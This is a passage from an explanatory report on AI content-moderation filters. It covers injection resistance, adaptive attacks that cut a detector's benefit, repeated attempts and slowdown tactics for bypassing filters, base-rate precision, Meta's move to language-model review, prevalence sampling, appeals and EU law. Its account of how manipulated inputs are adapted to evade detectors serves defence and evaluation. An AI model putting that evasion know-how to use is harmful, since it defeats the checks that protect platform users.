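| Classifier and self-review (Agentic Moderation) | Harmful answers: down 15 points to up 17 | About 1.5 s for the review | Not reported |

**Strict separation of policy and content** reduces the risk that the filter follows instructions embedded in the content it is judging. The operator puts the rules in a part of the input that users can't write to, marks everything else as material to be judged, and trains the model to ignore instructions in that material. It can also compute the score from the "Yes" and "No" logits alone, so the filter can only return a verdict. These measures add almost no latency. But the separation is learned rather than enforced, so embedded text can still shift the score. A specialised injection detector like PIGuard, which did well in BELLS-O, could add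 a further check on captions and on text extracted from images.

**Caps on output length and time** limit how slow or expensive a check can become. In the earlier example, where 10% of items led the filter to write 3,000 tokens, a cap of 600 would reduce the increase in total output from 90% to 10%. Limits on image size and the number of video frames do the same for input. A filter that answers in one token needs no output cap, which is another reason to keep reasoning off by default. Items that reach a cap should go to a short check or to review, because releasing them would let people bypass the filter by slowing it down.

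### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Most of these results come from fixed collections of examples, which don't change when a defence improves. But people trying to get past a filter notice which posts disappear, alter the next one, and copy whatever worked for others.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. Their detector was right 97.2% of the time on a fixed test. They then adapted the manipulated inputs to the detector as well as to the chatbot. The table shows the share of image inputs that led to harmful answers on each of the five models under the strongest adaptation they tried. The last column shows this share after they replaced the detector with a hardened version.

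| Model | No defence | Defence, fixed inputs | Defence, adapted inputs | Hardened detector, adapted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.6% | 33.9% | 61.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.9% | 31.6% | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 51.9% | 24.4% | 46.4% | 39.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.3% | 24.5% | 47.3% | 40.5% |

On Qwen3-VL-8B, the defence cut the rate of harmful answers by 32 points on fixed inputs but only 11 on adapted ones, so about a third of the benefit remained. On the other four models, a fifth or less remained. With the hardened detector, 38 to 53% of the original benefit remained. Hardening is therefore worthwhile, but even with it, the fixed test overstated the protection by about a factor of two. The researchers also adapted the inputs without access to the detector's internals, so keeping a filter's weights secret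 is not a sufficient defence.

Jing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested SelfGuard against attacks designed specifically to get past it. Its high scores show that it recognises many existing kinds of manipulation, including some it wasn't trained on, but they don't show how it would do against such targeted attacks.

An average score can hide a weakness that spammers could exploit. Only 191 of the 2,504 images in Hello Group's test, or 8%, have text fused into an AI-generated picture, the kind that Xuanwu handles worst. If spammers used this method until it made up half of the disguised images, Xuanwu's average would fall from 83% to about 60%. Once people have found a filter's weakest category, its score there matters more than its average. Most filters in BELLS-O had a similar weakness among disguised requests, and a router can have one too.

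People can also try more than once. If a filter catches 95% of manipulated posts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one post through. The real chance could be higher, because people learn from their failures, or lower, if every attempt has the same flaw. Limiting repeated attempts and suspending accounts that keep trying can therefore improve protection without changing the model. Showing users only the verdict also helps, because with an exact score they could tell whether each new version had come closer to passing.

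A more realistic test would give skilled testers the current filter, let them adapt to it for a fixed time, and count how many attempts they need to get past it. The operator would have to repeat the test after major updates, because results from an older version are weak evidence about the new one. Between tests, live monitoring can reveal new disguises. Hello Group checks its model against fresh samples every day, and when accuracy drops on one kind of content, an alarm prompts staff to collect new training examples.

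## What do the filter's errors do when it decides at scale?

When harm is rare, most of the posts a filter flags can be harmless, even if it is wrong about very few posts overall. Platforms therefore have to choose how certain a filter must be before it acts, and that choice should depend on the harm. Meta, which is handing much of its human review to language models, estimates that about one in eleven of its removals on Facebook is a mistake. The averages Meta has published suggest that the new models are a modest improvement, but don't show whom the remaining errors affect.

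### Why rare harm produces so many wrong flags

Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A filter with 95% recall catches 950 of them. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless posts, so only 4.5% of its flags are correct. In general:

precision = recall × h / (recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h))

Here h is the share of posts that are harmful. Recall is 95% throughout the table, and only the false-positive rate changes. The last column assumes that people check every flagged post, confirming 97% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirming 2% of the harmless ones.

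| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Precision after human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 70% |
| 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 24% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

Only the filter in the last row could reasonably remove posts by itself. The other two can select posts for people to check, but at a 2% false-positive rate, reviewers see 21 harmless posts for every harmful one, so almost a third of the removals are wrong even when reviewers are careful.

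At 100 million posts a day, the first filter flags about 2.1 million. If each check takes 30 seconds and a reviewer spends six hours a day on checks, the platform would need about 2,900 reviewers, whose pay would far exceed the cost of running the filter. With the second filter, it would need about 550.

An operator usually can't move down the table just by raising the threshold, because that also lowers recall. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chegini and colleagues tested caught only 40% of harmful items when they held its false-positive rate to 1%.

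### A different threshold for each harm

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the filter's score is a calibrated probability p that a post is harmful. Acting on the post does less expected damage than leaving it alone when:

p > W / (W + M)

How likely a post must be to be harmful before the filter acts depends on the damage from acting on a harmless post relative to the damage from missing a harmful one. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong flag, the filter should act on any post with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss, it should act only if the chance is at least 80%.

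An image of child abuse is close to the first case, at least when the filter hides the image and sends it to a trained reviewer. A wrong flag then causes a short delay and takes a minute of the reviewer's time. An ordinary insult is closer to the second case. If the filter misses it, one person reads something unpleasant, but wrongly removing sarcasm, political anger or a joke between friends silences someone who broke no rule.

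W also depends on what happens after the flag. Reporting a parent to the police over a bath-time photograph can do serious harm, so closing an account or making a report should require a higher threshold than sending suspected child abuse for review. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of suspected child exploitation to a US clearing house in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If 1% of those were mistaken, that would be over 26,000 mistaken reports in three months.

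In January 2025, Meta separated its thresholds for severe and mild violations, focusing its automated enforcement on illegal and severe content and allowing more ordinary speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had halved, while violating content's share of views hardly changed in most areas. This is encouraging evidence that a platform can be more lenient about mild violations without much more harm, though it comes from Meta's own measurements over a few months.

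Even a low error rate affects many people on a service of this size. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced that quarter. For every 100 billion items, that allows up to 100 million wrongful removals, or about a million a day. The true number may be well below that, but a software fault can raise it suddenly. In the following quarter, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a brief period.

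### Meta's move from reviewers to models

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta promised to switch only where a model had consistently outperformed its current methods.

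By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta aimed to reach at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report described in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026). People familiar with the plan told the newspaper it would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denied that this was the motive and pointed to quality, saying that in its latest tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

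Those percentages amount to a small improvement in precision. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 910 correctly and 90 wrongly. A model with 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer wrong ones would remove 1,001 correctly and 78 wrongly. Precision would rise from 91% to about 93%, and about one removal in 14 would still be a mistake. The gain is worthwhile if the model is also cheaper, but users would hardly notice it.

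In November, Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse picture. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they said the models often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. Users then have more trouble getting the mistake corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which one employee describes "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Others had told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few measures of how well the models perform. Meta rejects these criticisms.

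Both accounts could be true. Suppose 90% of reviews are in languages the model handles well, where it makes 20% fewer mistakes than people, and 10% are in languages it handles badly, where it makes 50% more. If people made mistakes equally often in both groups, the total would be:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

That is exactly 13% fewer mistakes overall, although one user in ten is much worse off. Meta has not published the error rates by language, country or type of violation that would rule this out. Nor has it published the number of posts in the tests or explained who decided which verdicts were correct. Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions. If similar decisions were also used to mark the tests, a model could score well by repeating the reviewers' habits, including their mistakes.

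The employees' accounts have the opposite weakness. They describe real failures but give no counts, so they can't show that wrongful removals have become more common. They also describe two changes at once. If Meta introduced the models and cut the teams that used to correct errors, users could be worse off even if the models make fewer mistakes than the reviewers did.

Meta's regular statistics do not settle the matter either. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision at the end of the first half of 2026 was about 91% on Facebook, compared with over 90% in the third quarter of 2025, and about 92% on Instagram, compared with over 87%. These figures show no sign of a collapse, and Instagram's precision may have improved. But they combine decisions by language models, older classifiers and people. Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of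 the content it acted on, with a third person settling disagreements, according to its page *Precision* (2025). That page puts a range of uncertainty around such estimates, but the half-year summary gives only the rounded averages.

A model's mistakes are also more consistent than people's. If a phrase in some dialect sounds like a threat but isn't one, some human reviewers will know this, so a few posts will stay up. A model that misreads the phrase will probably misread it every time, and people who speak that dialect will wrongly lose posts at a rate far above the filter's average error rate.

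It is unclear how many of these systems are multimodal. One of Meta's examples is a fake sporting-goods site that an AI system detected from a real shop's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Recognising a logo normally requires an image, so that system probably combines pictures and text. The system by Ahmed and colleagues, which compares advertisements with the websites they lead to, certainly combines them, as do the more recent Llama Guard models, which Meta built for chatbots. Of the models that took over half the review requests, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) says only that Meta built them on large language models. heise online adds that Meta used Google's Gemini before telling staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Gemini accepts images and video, but a company can also send it only text, and a model given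 only the caption would miss the knife post.

### Measuring the harm that a filter missed

A user whose post disappears can complain, but nobody appeals when a filter leaves a harmful post up. Platforms therefore estimate missed harm by sampling, much as an operator can audit what its router discards:

prevalence = views of violating content / all views

They count views because a few posts can account for most of the exposure. Suppose 100 harmful posts get past the other checks. Without the filter, 99 of them would be seen ten times each and one would be seen a million times. A filter that catches only the 99 has 99% recall but prevents only about 0.1% of the harmful views.

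Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes how the company samples views at random, has people label the content, and calculates the share of views that contain violations. Like Pinterest, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. For very rare harms, the sample may contain too few violations for an estimate, in which case Meta gives only an upper limit. The measurement excludes private conversations. Meta told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not give comparable prevalence figures for misinformation.

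Precise estimates of prevalence need very large samples. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08%. With simple random sampling, a 95% range that narrow would require more than a million labelled views. Meta's uneven sampling reduces this number, but a platform would still have good reason to want a model to do the labelling.

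The model that Dobi and colleagues use at Pinterest labels over a million items a day, about a hundred times as many as human reviewers did, and the cost per label fell by about 95%. Before Pinterest uses the model for a policy, the model's labels must match those of policy experts closely enough on a test set. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically renews the experts' test set in case the rules, the content or the model have changed. On these test sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' and its F1 within 0.5%.

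Prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so any platform that relies on reports will have a poor idea of what its users see. For many policies, shifts in topic and inconsistent labels caused more of the variation in the daily estimate than sampling did. Labelling more posts doesn't make the labels more consistent, but a clearer policy prompt might.

The greatest danger in this method is that the labelling model misses the same things as the filter. Suppose a filter removes 800 of 1,000 harmful posts, and a labelling model then checks everything that passed. The model catches 90% of violations on the experts' test set, but it was trained on much the same material as the filter, so it finds only 60 (30%) of the 200 harmful posts that got through. The operator divides 60 by 0.9 to correct for the model's known miss rate and estimates that 67 got through. The filter's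 recall then appears to be 92% instead of 80%. If the same model did both jobs with the same prompt, it would find almost none of the 200, and the filter's estimated recall would be close to 100%.

Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping the labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. Separate models can still share a weakness, and the published comparison with human reviewers covers the test sets as a whole, not the violations that enforcement missed. Random human checks find few of these violations when harm is rare. If the 140 posts that both models missed are among a million, reviewers who check 10,000 at random would find only one or two on average. They would probably find more by checking posts that users reported but both models cleared, or posts on which a model from another developer disagrees. Because those posts aren't a random sample, reviewers could use them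 to find a shared weakness but not to estimate how many violations it lets through.

Meta now faces this problem too. It announced in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In the following report, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen by about 30% in half a year, from between 0.10 and 0.11%. Meta credited language models that it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement, and it may well be right. But a new way of labelling can move the figure by more than the improvement Meta reports. When Meta changed its reviewers' training in late 2025, measured nudity on Instagram rose by about half without, in Meta's view, a real increase. To separate the effect of new labelling from a real decline, Meta could have people and the model label the same sample and publish both results.

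### Appeals and human review

Appeals are supposed to correct the mistakes that remain, but only for users who file them. Suppose a filter removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of those removals are wrong. If users appeal a tenth of the wrong removals and 80% of those appeals succeed, the platform restores 80 posts, and the other 920 stay down.

The success rate also depends on who hears the appeal. A second check by the same model corrects random errors but not systematic ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who wrongly lose a Facebook or Instagram account can often appeal only to more AI. Meta's stated policy, however, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), is that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. For removed posts, Meta says only that users can still appeal, not that a person will review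 the appeal.

In its *Multiple Case Decision* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's decision to permanently disable an account that had posted severe threats against a journalist, but had concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts generally. More than 750 members of the public sent comments, and many said that they had received no explanation or couldn't appeal, and that decisions seemed automatic even on appeal, as Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports. People who lost an account are more likely to comment than people who got one back, and users can't see whether a person was involved. But if people do decide these appeals, Meta could easily tell users so.

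The speed of correction matters as well as the filter's accuracy. Wallace describes how, on October 17, 2026, Meta wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Restoring the account could not make up for the time the organisers had lost. Meta blamed automated security protections, so a content filter was apparently not at fault, but an error by one would have had the same effect. That month, Meta told Brazil's electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, which few other users can expect.

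In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect that language models would bring fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and accept independent oversight. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study that will draw on early access to Meta's new system. It asked for evidence on appeals, audits, less common languages and content that combines text with images, video or audio. The access is confidential, so how much outsiders learn will depend on what the Board can publish.

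The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is more sceptical. When platforms turned to automated moderation at the start of the pandemic in 2020, it argued that the practice should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), the second part of an EFF series, York and McSherry accept that it has become permanent. They quote the principle that companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". They also urge lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation, directly or in effect. A law that punishes platforms for every harmful post they miss could have that effect without mentioning AI, because penalties for misses lower the best threshold for removing all kinds of speech.

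### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms use automated moderation but neither requires nor forbids it. When a platform removes or demotes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation in the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and may not rely solely on automation. Article 21 lets users take disputes to an independent body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from most of these duties.

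Having only a language model review an appeal would therefore break EU rules. But the law does not specify how much work a human reviewer must do. A reviewer who approves one of the model's verdicts every few seconds adds little protection, and a user would struggle to prove that this had happened.

Article 15 requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. The law sets no maximum for that rate, and the article doesn't define how to measure it. In the example above, where 1,000 of 10,000 removals were wrong, a platform that sampled its removals would report an error rate of 10%, while one that counted only successful appeals would report 0.8%. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the filter missed. A regulator comparing two platforms would need to know which method each used.

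Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Meta organised its report on Facebook for April to September 2024 around these articles. Such reports could show whether a model that performs well on average performs badly in languages such as Maltese or Estonian. They need not cover Amharic or Burmese, so many of the users most exposed to weak language coverage will have to rely on what platforms choose to publish.
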